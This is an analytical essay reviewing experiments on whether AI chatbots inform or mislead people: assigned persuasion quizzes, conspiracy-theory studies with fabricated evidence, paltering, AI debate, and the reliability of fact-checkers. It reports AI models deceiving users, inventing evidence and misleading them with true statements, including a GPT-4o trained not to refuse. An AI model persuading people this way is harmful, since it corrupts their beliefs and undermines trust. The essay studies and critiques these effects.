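The questions came from three sets of 18. Trivia questions asked whether a statement was true, such as "Venison is the name of ox meat" (false). "Illusion" questions paired a real answer with an invented one. One asked whether the Incas or the made-up "Shiamesh" lacked a written language. Forecasting questions asked about events two weeks away, such as whether Tesla's share price would be higher. In a follow-up with 559 people and the model DeepSeek v3, the researchers replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and about conspiracies, some of which were real.

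| Persuader | Accuracy alone | Persuader argued for the right answer | Persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% (+12.2) | 55.1% (−15.1) |
| Human participants | 70.2% | 78.0% (+7.8) | 62.4% (−7.8) |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% (+8.3) | 57.8% (−17.5) |

Claude influenced people more than the human persuaders did, both toward right answers and toward wrong ones. People chose the answer it argued for 89% of the time when it was truthful and 46% of the time when it was deceptive. Much of that gap existed without any persuasion, since people working alone chose the right answer 70% of the time, so the truth helps a persuader less than the gap suggests.

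Talking with Claude also made people more confident in their answers, with an average confidence of 78.9% compared with 66.5% among people working alone. But half of Claude's arguments were truthful and half deceptive, and people's overall accuracy was about 69%, slightly below the 70.2% of people working alone. The confidence scale ran from 0 to 100 even though there were only two answers, so these figures may not be exact probabilities. Still, confidence rose by about 12 points with no gain in accuracy. A Brier gain would penalize that change, but a count of right answers would not detect it.

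Claude's style may partly explain this. It used words such as "absolutely" and "completely" more often than the human persuaders did, and people complied more with persuaders who used them. This is only a correlation, but a persuader can use such words just as easily when arguing for a wrong answer.

The forecasting questions had no answer yet on the day of the quiz. Persuaders saw how each quantity had moved over the previous two weeks, and Claude was instructed to treat the outcome it thought most likely as correct. Liu and colleagues scored accuracy two weeks later, on 24 February 2025, using what had happened, but they scored compliance by treating the earlier trend as the right answer.

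The trend matched the outcome on 14 of the 18 questions. On the other four, an honest persuader relying on the trend would have pushed people toward the wrong answer and a dishonest one toward the right answer, which makes the difference between honest and dishonest persuasion less clear. When the forecasting questions are excluded, Claude's truthful arguments raised accuracy by about 14 points and its deceptive ones lowered it by about 19.

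### When do the gains and losses cancel out?

These results let us work out how often a system has to be right before people are better off listening to it. Let *s* be the share of questions on which it argues for the right answer, *G* the gain in accuracy when it does, and *L* the loss when it argues for the wrong one. Then

$$\text{net effect} = sG-(1-s)L$$

The gains and losses cancel out when

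$$s = \frac{L}{G+L}$$

For Claude, this break-even share is 15.1 / (12.2 + 15.1), or about 55%. A system that persuaded people as Claude did but was right 90% of the time would raise their accuracy by about 9.5 points. If it were right half the time, as in the experiment, it would lower their accuracy by about 1.5 points.

| Persuader and questions | Gain | Loss | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
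| Claude, all questions | 12.2 | 15.1 | 55% |
| Claude, without forecasts | about 14 | about 19 | about 58% |
| Claude, without very easy questions | 15.3 | 10.9 | 42% |
| Human participants | 7.8 | 7.8 | 50% |
| DeepSeek, follow-up questions | 8.3 | 17.5 | 68% |

The table shows how much the result depends on which questions are included. Twelve of the original 54 questions were so easy that over 90% of people working alone got them right. On these, a truthful persuader could improve accuracy very little, but a deceptive one could reduce it a lot. Without them, Claude's break-even share falls below one half, so people would gain on average even from a system that was wrong slightly more often than right.

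The number of right and wrong answers available to change also matters. In the full quiz, people working alone got about 70 answers in 100 right and 30 wrong. Claude's truthful arguments corrected the equivalent of 41% of the wrong answers, while its deceptive ones reversed only 22% of the right ones. The losses were still larger in total because there were more right answers to lose. DeepSeek's higher break-even share is partly due to its easier quiz, on which people working alone scored 75.3%.

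The estimates are also imprecise. A rough calculation from the published standard deviations gives a margin of error of about 12 percentage points for Claude's 55% and about 13 for DeepSeek's 68%, so the two models may not differ.

The calculation also assumes that people would respond the same way to a system that was right more often, but Liu and colleagues' own data suggest they wouldn't.

### What happens when people catch the AI?

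The researchers looked for moments when a quiz taker remained at least 80% confident in the right answer while the persuader argued for the wrong one. They took this as a sign that the person had seen through the argument. Afterwards, compliance with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%, and compliance with DeepSeek fell from 67.0% to 57.4%. Among people who caught a human persuader, compliance barely changed, going from 60.0% to 59.1%.

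People also complied with Claude less as the quiz went on, mostly when it argued for the wrong answer. In those cases, compliance fell by about 1.6 points per question, or 14 points between the first question and the tenth. When Claude argued for the right answer, compliance fell by less than half a point per question, which could have been due to chance. People seem to have become more selective, which would improve their accuracy. These analyses are weaker evidence than the main results because Liu and colleagues did not plan them in advance.

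This defence against wrong arguments only works when a person already knows the answer or at least strongly suspects it. A system that is nearly always right also gives people few chances to catch its mistakes, so they would probably trust it more than the quiz takers trusted Claude. Its truthful answers would then help them more, and its rare mistakes would do more harm.

### Looking up political facts

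People don't usually consult chatbots that have been told to win an argument. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to ordinary use in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. They asked 1,147 people in the UK to research political topics, 584 with a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) and 563 with an internet search engine.

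Before and after their research, participants rated their agreement with 16 statements, half true and half false, on a seven-point scale. The statements covered climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each person researched two of these topics and rated the other two without looking them up, so the researchers could subtract any change that came from answering the same questions twice.

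Doing research made people better at telling true statements from false ones. Among chatbot users, average agreement with true statements rose by 0.13 points and agreement with false ones fell by 0.18. Among search users, the rise was 0.08 and the fall was 0.10. These changes are small on a scale that spans six points, and both groups still agreed with many of the false statements. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes on average, compared with 20 for search users.

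Luettgau and colleagues' results are too imprecise to support their conclusion that chatbots and search work equally well. In their model, research improved discernment by 0.26 units, and the estimated difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.13. They had decided in advance to treat any difference between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible. Showing equivalence would require the whole plausible range to fall within those limits, but it extends past both. The data are consistent with chatbots being as effective as search, a third less effective, or 50% more effective.

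In separate trials with 1,711 people, the researchers told GPT-4o either to support whatever the user already believed or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction detectably changed people's discernment compared with ordinary GPT-4o. This may not conflict with the large effects Liu and colleagues found, because the two studies averaged their results differently. When a model argues for random sides, it pushes some people toward the truth and others away from it, and these effects can cancel out in an overall average. Liu and colleagues would also have found little effect if they had combined the truthful and deceptive questions in their quiz. A fairer test of the persuasive GPT-4o would separately score the conversations in which it argued for the truth and those in which it argued against it.

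Chatbots have also taught people political facts in other trials. Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, randomly assigned people to ChatGPT, Google Search or no help in two nationally representative experiments, on US crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than those with no help, and about as much as those who used Google.

A chatbot may do better when it has a reliable source to draw on. Ash, Galletta and Opocher built BallotBot, which had access to California's official guide to the referendums of November 2024. Voters who used BallotBot answered in-depth questions better than those who used a digital version of the guide, and they were less overconfident. Their lower overconfidence is encouraging because Claude made people much surer in the quiz.

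The comparison between chatbots and search has changed since Luettgau and colleagues ran their trials. Their chatbots mostly had no web access, and many search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results. The AI Security Institute, the UK government body behind the research, acknowledges in its summary, *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, that newer models may produce different results.

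### Two AI systems arguing opposite sides

A person who can't check an AI system's answer might judge it better after hearing another system argue against it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using Claude Opus 4.5, a much newer model than those in the quiz or the political trials. They mainly wanted to know whether debate could help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

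The researchers wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Participants chose the statement they thought was true, read a debate in which two copies of Claude each defended one statement for three turns, and chose again. About half the participants started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. In another condition, a single copy of Claude acted as a consultant, arguing for one statement while the participant asked it questions.

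Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, an improvement unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.028). With a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75%. Carro and colleagues assigned the consultant to each side of every question in separate runs, so it defended the false statement about half the time. As in Liu and colleagues' quiz, an adviser that is right half the time should leave average accuracy roughly unchanged, so this result doesn't mean that advice from one AI system is useless.

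In the debates, both statements had an equally capable advocate, so the improvement suggests that the true one was easier to defend. If this holds up, people could benefit from a debate without anyone knowing in advance which side was right.

However, the experiment was small. The percentages are consistent with 38 right answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 after it. Participants in the debate condition also started below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of the rise could be a return toward chance. Their final accuracy was about 9 points higher than that of participants who talked with the consultant, but by a rough calculation, groups this small would show a gap of that size about one time in four even if the two methods were equally good.

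The benefits for people may not extend to AI judges. Without added prior beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be due to chance.

### Do the gains carry over to new questions?

An AI system would do more good if people who learned one fact from it could then answer related questions. Carro and colleagues tested this by having some participants read a debate on one question and then answer another on the same topic. For instance, someone who believes that supersonic airliners never existed might read a debate about US policy on them in the 1970s and then be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. If the debate corrected her belief, she should choose the commercial flight.

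Carro and colleagues say that the benefit of debate transferred to a new question, but the evidence for this is weak. Accuracy was 50.56% before the debate and 58.43% on the new question afterwards. The plausible range for the second figure is 49% to 67%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. After correction for the number of tests, the p-value was 1.0, the highest possible.

The argument for transfer relies on people having similar final scores whether they answered the original question or a new one. The difference was only 0.8 points, but the plausible range for the new questions ran from about 13 points worse to 15 points better, so most of the benefit could disappear on new questions. A larger experiment might well find transfer, since an 8-point difference would matter if it were real.

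Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, looked for a more general skill over a longer period. For a month, 67 people judged whether news headlines and their images were real or fake. They discussed each item with GPT-4o, which could search the web, and judged it again. They then judged new items without help.

The conversations improved accuracy by an average of 21% on the items people discussed, but accuracy on the new items that followed was 15.3% lower in week 4 than at the start. Experiments on conspiracy theories have found that a conversation can reduce a particular false belief for months, so a correction may last without making people any better at judging new items.

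It's less clear that the AI made people's skills worse. Rani and colleagues also tested how well people judged items at the start of each session, before they talked with GPT-4o, and these results did not change significantly over the month. The decline appeared only in the test after the conversations. People may have come to rely on the chatbot's help, but they may also have been tired by then or have tried less hard as the study went on. The study can't separate these explanations because it had no comparison group without the chatbot.

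The 21% improvement was also measured under unusually good conditions. Before the study, the researchers tested the AI on 55 items and removed the 6 it misclassified. In ordinary use, no one would remove such items, and a persuasive chatbot would argue for the wrong verdict on about one in nine.

### Effects on groups

People also learn from one another, so an AI system could affect the beliefs of those who never talk with it. Proma and colleagues, whose well-informed chatbot moved people's ratings of political statements toward the truth, also tested whether the chatbot changed whom people listened to. After each round, participants saw six sets of responses and chose three sources to follow. In the treatment group, one of the six sets came from the chatbot, a version of GPT-4o-mini that adapted its style to each person.

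People were divided over the chatbot. About 38% of the treatment group followed it in all three rounds, while 30% never did. If people had picked a source at random in each round, each figure would have been 12.5%.

The treatment group also followed more accurate people. On a scale where 0 is fully accurate and 4 is fully inaccurate, the people they followed averaged 1.55, compared with 2.02 in the control group. Proma and colleagues left the chatbot out of this average so that its own accuracy wouldn't count. To match this, they left out the most accurate person each control group member followed.

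That adjustment favours the treatment group. Suppose someone in the control group follows three people who score 1, 2 and 3, where lower is better. Removing the best leaves an average of 2.5. Now suppose someone in the treatment group follows the chatbot and two people picked at random from those three. Removing the chatbot leaves an expected average of 2. The difference of 0.5 would appear even if both groups were equally good at choosing people. Some of the published gap may be real, but the method could account for a good part of it.

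When Carro and colleagues pooled the answers of several people who had read the same kind of debate, giving more weight to confident answers, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion did not improve individual accuracy in groups that talked after reading a debate, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

### From assigned persuasion to ordinary use

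Assigned persuasion is a good way to establish cause and effect. Liu and colleagues chose at random which answer Claude would defend, so differences in the people or the questions can't explain the gap between its truthful and deceptive results. Their quiz shows that the same model can both inform and mislead people, and roughly how much it does each under the experiment's conditions.

*What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) points out that random assignment identifies the effect of being put in a condition, but the conversation that follows also depends on the person. A therapist and an internet troll assigned to the same rude chatbot would have very different conversations with it. In the quiz, someone who asked Claude for evidence would have received different arguments from someone who agreed at once. We can therefore credit the change in accuracy to Claude's instructions,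 but not to any particular argument or choice of words.

Whether an AI system moves people toward the truth may depend heavily on the users themselves. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026), a study of changes in political knowledge and confidence, concludes that users' engagement and political efficacy (their sense that they can understand and influence politics) matter more than the model's explanations. Liu and colleagues required at least two messages from each side on every question, which ensured more engagement than many everyday users may show.

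Ordinary users also want different things from a chatbot. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), information seeking, writing and work on documents made up 89.5% of users' requests in political conversations. Someone who wants help with a letter to a government office hasn't asked the chatbot to settle a question, but she may still pick up a false belief, and may never notice that her view has changed. A quiz taken before and after advice can't measure how often this happens.

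The biggest difference is in which questions the assistant gets wrong. In the quiz, a random draw spread wrong advice evenly over easy and hard questions. An ordinary assistant probably makes more of its mistakes on obscure or disputed subjects, where its users are also less able to catch them. Two assistants that are each right 90% of the time could therefore have quite different effects if they make their mistakes on different questions. Users may reject most of the bad advice on questions they can already answer, but they will probably accept more of it on subjects they know little about.

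## Is it enough to check whether the AI's statements are true?

Measuring an AI system's effect on people's beliefs requires participants, two rounds of questions and a control group, whereas checking its statements requires only the text. A developer can have a second AI system pick out the factual claims in a set of test conversations and look each one up on the web. The resulting score for claim accuracy would be a convenient substitute for measuring the accuracy of users' beliefs.

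Checking whether the AI's statements are true isn't a reliable way to tell whether it moves people's beliefs toward the truth. People draw conclusions that go beyond the statements they read, so true statements can lead them to a false conclusion, and vice versa.

### True statements, false conclusions

Suppose an assistant tells a user that most bats are active at night, that many find insects by listening for echoes of their own calls, and that these species tend to have small eyes. All of this is true, but the user may wrongly infer that bats are probably blind. If her credence that bats are blind rises from 0.40 to 0.70, her signed shift is −0.30 and her Brier gain is −0.33.

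Another assistant tells her that sound travels faster in water than in air because water is denser. Sound does travel faster in water, but because water is so hard to compress. Greater density on its own slows sound down. If her credence that sound travels faster in water rises from 0.40 to 0.70, her Brier gain is +0.27. A fact-checker would find an error in this assistant's explanation but none in what the first assistant said.

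Researchers call the first assistant's technique paltering, which means using truthful statements to create a false impression. *Machine Bullshit* (2025), a study of how language models disregard the truth, lists it as a separate category from unverified claims. The paper also proposes an index that compares what a model asserts with what it appears to believe. Let *p* be the probability that the model internally gives to a statement, and let *y* be 1 if it asserts that the statement is true and 0 if it asserts that it is false. Then

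$$\text{bullshit index} = 1-\left|\,\mathrm{corr}(p,y)\,\right|$$

The index is near 1 when a model's assertions are unrelated to its beliefs and near 0 when the two are strongly correlated. A model that palters, misleading people with statements it believes, can get a low score. So can a consistent liar, because the formula ignores the sign of the correlation. Comparing a model's statements with its beliefs therefore doesn't show whether the user ends up misled.

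*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how true news reports can mislead. One report says that a police officer was present when an attack began, and a later one says that he died. A reader may conclude that he was the first victim, though neither report gives the order of the deaths. Hu and colleagues showed selected truthful posts about six news events to AI agents built on 14 language models. Twelve of the models accepted the suggested rumours more than 65% of the time. The readers were AI systems, so these figures don't measure how often people would make the same mistake. The study counted acceptance as an error when the posts did not establish the rumour, rather than when the rumour was false.

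### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, measured both the accuracy of claims and people's beliefs. Their paper is an expanded version of *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*.

Participants in the United States named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI system restated it in one sentence, and only people who rated their belief in that sentence between 25 and 75 out of 100 continued. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory, chosen at random. Each participant sent up to ten messages and rated the sentence again. Because everyone started out unsure, the two groups were alike and had room to move in either direction. The experiment had no group without persuasion, but in earlier experiments of this kind, people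 who discussed an unrelated topic barely changed their beliefs.

The first three studies used GPT-4o. Study 1 used a version that researchers had trained not to refuse requests, and Studies 2 and 3 used the standard version. In Studies 1 and 2, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. In Study 3, the model was instructed to always use accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it argued for.

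One participant in Study 2 gave a rating of 49 to the idea that the government controls behaviour by spraying chemicals from aircraft. GPT-4o supported the idea with fabricated evidence, and her rating rose to 99.

To measure claim accuracy, the researchers used AI models to extract 95,707 claims from the conversations, about 35 from each. They focused on the 12 or 13 per conversation that were concrete enough to check and relevant to the theory. Perplexity's Sonar, a language model that searches the web, rated each claim from 0 (false) to 100 (true). The researchers counted claims rated below 40 as false.

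| | Study 1: safeguards removed | Study 2: standard | Study 3: told to be accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,092 | 814 | 818 |
| Change in belief, arguing for the theory | +13.6 | +11.9 | +4.6 |
| Change in belief, arguing against it | −12.1 | −12.9 | −11.0 |
| Claim accuracy, arguing for | 65.0 | 67.5 | 85.6 |
| Claim accuracy, arguing against | 77.2 | 87.0 | 89.9 |
| False claims, arguing for | 26.5% | 22.8% | 5.9% |
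| False claims, arguing against | 11.8% | 4.5% | 4.0% |

When the model was free to invent evidence, it raised and lowered belief by similar amounts on average, but very large changes were more common when it argued against a theory. In Study 1, 16% of participants who heard arguments against a theory moved at least 40 points in the model's direction, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments in favour.

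Simply telling the model to be accurate greatly improved its effect on people's beliefs. The instruction reduced the model's ability to promote conspiracy theories by more than 60% and had little effect on its ability to argue against them. The break-even share is how often the model must argue for the right side before people's beliefs become more accurate on average. If we treat all the theories as false, this share was 53% in Study 1 and 48% in Study 2, but only 29% in Study 3.

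### Why accurate claims still misled people

Claim accuracy was a poor guide to which conversations were harmful. In Study 3, the model's claims scored 85.6 for accuracy when it promoted a theory, which raised belief in the theory, and 89.9 when it argued against one, which lowered belief. A developer who saw only the accuracy scores would think the two sets of conversations were almost equally good.

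The model that argued against conspiracy theories in Study 1 made false claims twice as often as the model that promoted them in Study 3 (11.8% against 5.9%). But the Study 1 model moved people 12 points away from the theories, while the Study 3 model moved people nearly 5 points toward them. Ranking the models by claim accuracy would therefore favor the Study 3 model, even though the Study 1 model had a far better effect on people's beliefs.

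The small average effect in Study 3 also combines two kinds of conversation. In 14.8% of the conversations where the researchers told the model to promote a theory, it didn't try to. Often it began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations, which implies a rise of about 8 points in the others. By this rough calculation, a little under half of the improvement over Study 2 came from conversations in which the model changed sides or declined to argue, and the rest came from weaker persuasion. A model that stuck to its assigned side and used mostly accurate claims was still about two thirds as persuasive as one that could invent evidence.

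Among the conversations promoting a theory, Costello and colleagues also looked at the quarter with the most accurate claims. Belief in the theory rose by 10.7 points in Study 1, 11.5 in Study 2 and 5.1 in Study 3, close to the averages for all such conversations. They suggest that the model was paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, for instance by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out the context. They distinguish the "local" truth of each claim from the "global" truth of the conclusion the claims support.

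This comparison is weaker evidence than the main results because conversations were not randomly assigned to contain accurate claims. A model has more accurate things to say about a theory that is partly true. About 9% of the theories were not rated false, and if all of them fell in the most accurate quarter, they would make up more than a third of it. Some of the rise in belief there could therefore have been justified.

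Study 4 avoids this problem because the researchers randomly assigned 1,272 people to one of four newer models. They again allowed the models to invent evidence. The table shows the results when they told each model to promote the theory.

| Model | Conversations in which it tried to | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
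| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions. It made few false claims and left people less inclined to believe the theories, so the two measures agree on it, but they disagree on how the other three models compare. Claude made false claims about half as often as Grok or Gemini but raised belief by at least as much, though its lead over Grok in raising belief could be due to chance. Checking only whether claims were true would have made Claude look much safer than Grok or Gemini.

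### Does "conspiracy theory" mean "false"?

These results count as movement toward or away from the truth only if the theories are false. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that some conspiracy theories are true, and they use the category as a stand-in for claims that are unlikely given the evidence. To check this, they had the AI fact-checker rate each participant's theory, and it rated 91% as false, 2% as true, and the rest in between.

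Errors on this scale would not change the overall finding. In Study 1, arguments for the theories raised belief by 13.6 points. If 2% of the theories were true and belief in them rose by the same amount, the average movement away from the truth would be 13.1 points. Even if the 9% not rated false were all true, it would be 11.2 points.

The label is less reliable for individual topics. Participants' theories ranged from a faked Moon landing to a laboratory origin for COVID-19, and the second is much harder to dismiss. The same fact-checker also rated both the claims and the theories, so a systematic mistake, such as too much trust in official accounts, could skew both sets of ratings in the same direction.

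### More claims, less accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) varied how persuasive the models were, rather than which side they took, as the conspiracy experiments did. In three studies with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues. The researchers measured persuasion as the change in agreement, in percentage points, compared with a control group. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages.

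Overall, 81% of the claims scored above 50 out of 100, which the researchers counted as accurate. The most persuasive instruction was to present a lot of high-quality facts and evidence. It was 27% more persuasive than telling models to be as persuasive as they could, but it made the strongest persuaders less accurate. With this instruction, 62% of the claims from the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions.

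An accuracy percentage doesn't show how many true and false claims a user received. GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation under the information instruction and fewer than 10 under the other instructions. That is roughly 16 accurate and 10 inaccurate claims, compared with about 8 accurate and 2 inaccurate. Whether users ended up better informed depends on which claims they believed and what they inferred from them.

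Other changes to the models had mixed effects:

| Change | Persuasion (percentage points) | Share of claims that were accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the reply that another model predicts will persuade best (Llama models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Using GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Training on earlier persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
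| Telling Llama to use fabricated information | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

In the first two rows, persuasion rose as accuracy fell. But fabrication did not make a model more persuasive, and training on persuasive conversations improved accuracy without detectably reducing persuasion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues therefore think the inaccurate claims may be a by-product of trying to persuade rather than the reason the persuasion succeeds. This could happen because a model asked for more and more supporting facts runs out of good ones.

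Later experiments support the idea that volume matters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared six AI models with human persuaders across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. On political issues, the AI systems shifted opinions by 8.2 points more than ordinary participants did, 5.9 more than professional canvassers and 4.6 more than elite competitive debaters. When the researchers limited the AI systems to messages of human length at human speed, the number of claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and the systems lost their advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching. Emphatic wording, which may have helped Claude in the quiz with honest and dishonest persuaders, did not explain the advantage here, because the AI systems used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders did.

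Claim accuracy varied widely in the study. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. With so few groups, the gap between those figures is uncertain. The study has more direct evidence that people couldn't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Listeners' feeling of having learned a lot was also as closely associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

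User ratings are therefore not an easy substitute for either measure. In the first conspiracy study, participants rated the chatbot's arguments as stronger and more informative when it promoted a conspiracy theory, even though its claims were less accurate.

Neither of the experiments on political persuasion can be used to score whether a model moved people's beliefs toward the truth, because both mainly measured agreement with policy positions, which aren't labeled true or false. They show that attempts to make a model more persuasive can make its claims less accurate, but they don't show whether its users' factual beliefs became less accurate.

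### Finding the fault and measuring the effect

A claim check identifies the particular statement that is wrong, so someone can correct it. After their experiments, Costello and colleagues had a second chatbot read the conversations in which the first had promoted a theory, then rebut its false claims in a new conversation with the participant. In Study 1, belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. There is less to rebut when the original statements were true and the problem was what they left out.

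Claim checks can also catch errors that no belief question covers. The user who learned that density makes sound faster would do well on the question about water, but she might then wrongly expect sound to travel faster in lead than in aluminium, because lead is denser. A study with only the water question would record a gain and miss the new misconception, while a fact-checker would find the error in the assistant's explanation.

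Belief scores are needed to measure how much an AI's statements affect what people believe. They can reveal harm from a conversation that contained no false statements, or show that a false statement did little damage. They can also track an effect over time. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on political opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. Checking the accuracy of the claims would not have detected this drop, because the claims had not changed.

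However, people's private beliefs do not determine what they will pass on. In Study 4 of the conspiracy experiments, participants wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation. When a model argued against the theory, the share willing to post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points. When a model argued for it, that share rose by no more than 8.8 points in any of the four cases, even though belief had risen substantially in three of them.

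Developers could also check the step from the statements to the conclusion. Hu and colleagues built a monitor that looks for a single post that supports a conclusion without extra assumptions. When AI agents were given its assessments, their accuracy in deciding which claims to accept rose by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points. Such a monitor would flag the conclusion about the first victim, because neither report gives the order of the deaths. But it could also wrongly flag a sound conclusion that depends on combining two posts, and it can't detect an important fact that nobody mentioned. If a model's claims are accurate but its users' beliefs become less accurate, a developer has to examine what the model left out as well as what it said.

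## Who decides what is true?

Scores for beliefs and claims both depend on truth labels. In the experiments described so far, these labels came mostly from researchers who wrote their own questions and from AI systems that looked up claims on the web. Other studies rely on experts, professional fact-checkers or large groups of ordinary readers, and governments have started to set their own standards for truthful AI.

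These certifiers differ in how fast they work, what they can judge, how they go wrong, and who could capture them by gaining control of their verdicts.

| Certifier | How it reaches a verdict | What it can cover | Speed | Main errors | Who could capture it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records and answer keys | Researchers look up answers or write true and false statements | Questions with a documented answer | Ready before the study | Mistakes, ambiguous wording | Whoever chooses the questions |
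| Expert consensus | Specialists weigh the evidence | Technical subjects with enough evidence | Months to years | Shared assumptions | Funders, professional bodies |
| Professional fact-checkers | Journalists trace sources and editors pick a rating | Newsworthy public claims | Days to weeks | Inconsistency on half-truths | Funders, owners, political allies |
| Crowds | Many readers rate a claim or a correction | Posts that readers can look up | Hours to days | Partisanship, guesswork | Organised groups of raters |
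| AI fact-checkers | A model searches the web and gives a rating | Almost any written claim | Seconds | Rejecting true claims, sharing errors with the AI it checks | Developers, people who plant false pages |
| Public authorities | Officials publish statistics, rulings or guidance | Matters within their remit | Days to years | Political pressure, slow revision | The government of the day |

A forecast can also be checked against later events. None of these checks can supply right answers to questions of values, such as those asked in deliberative polls.

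### Answer keys and expert judgement

Researchers who write their own statements can label each one true or false before the experiment starts. Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements for debates between copies of Claude, with ten pairs on each of ten topics, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Because they controlled the wording, they could make sure that one statement in each pair was right and the other wrong.

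People who write answer keys tend to choose questions with clear answers. *FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that most fact-checking datasets focus on cases where the evidence plainly supports or refutes a claim. Fact-checkers often face incomplete or contradictory evidence. An AI system could score well on such a dataset and still mislead people when they ask it questions with less clear answers.

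Expert authors make mistakes too. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, written by mathematicians to test AI systems. In June 2026 its publisher, the research organisation Epoch AI, released a corrected version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The label error rate (the share of truth labels that are wrong) may be lower, because a problem can contain an error and still have the right official answer. But mathematicians agree unusually well about what counts as a correct solution, so we can hardly assume that experts' answer keys in other fields are free of errors.

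An error in the answer key is most likely to go unnoticed on questions that few people can answer. Almost anyone can check where an Olympic Games took place, but testing whether a very capable AI system teaches people the truth about an advanced subject requires those harder questions.

Experts also disagree about ordinary news. In *NewsBench* (2026), specialists judged whether factual claims in AI-written news reports were true. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.39. Alpha is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Researchers commonly want at least 0.8.

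An alpha of 0.39 measures how much the experts agreed beyond chance, not the share of claims they agreed on. If each verdict were simply true or false and the two were equally common, a pair of experts would have disagreed on about 30% of claims. If 90% of the verdicts were "true", they would have disagreed on only about 11%, because two people who nearly always answer "true" would agree most of the time by chance. Agreement was low, so the researchers had their most senior experts settle the final labels, though this didn't make the hard claims any clearer.

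Expert opinion can also change after a certifier has relied on it. In September 2020 PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, rejected a claim that people had manipulated the coronavirus, citing researchers who said this was impossible. It withdrew the article in May 2021, explaining that the researchers' assertion was "now more widely disputed" (quoted in Friedman's *Checking the Fact Checkers*). PolitiFact now treated the question as open, but did not conclude that the claim was true. A study that had used the first verdict as a truth label would therefore have lost that label eight months later.

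### How often do fact-checkers agree?

Professional fact-checkers choose a claim, gather evidence, and publish a verdict with their reasons. Many also give a rating. PolitiFact uses six, from "true" to "pants on fire", while the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker gives misleading statements from one to four Pinocchios. Poynter (2017), a journalism institute, described choosing a rating as an editorial method, not a scientific one, and noted that editors' standards may drift over time.

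Fact-checking organisations seldom check the same claim, so a researcher who takes a verdict from one usually can't test it by seeing whether another agrees. *Lost in translation* (2023) examined fact-checks from around the world and estimated that only 11.7% covered a claim that someone had checked before. Altuncu and colleagues collected 118,112 claims from 39 organisations that publish in English and found that about 6% overlapped with another organisation's.

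When organisations check the same claim, how much they agree depends on how clear the claim is. *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with the *Post*'s Fact Checker on statements by candidates in the 2016 presidential election. The two agreed fairly well on obvious truths and outright falsehoods, but much less on statements rated around "half true" or "mostly false". They agreed on 49 of the 77 statements both had checked, or 64%. An early draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), gave a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, a measure that, like alpha, corrects for agreement by chance. Agreement was similar among five organisations that checked claims during Brazil's 2022 election, which agreed on 97 of 142 overlapping checks, or 68%.

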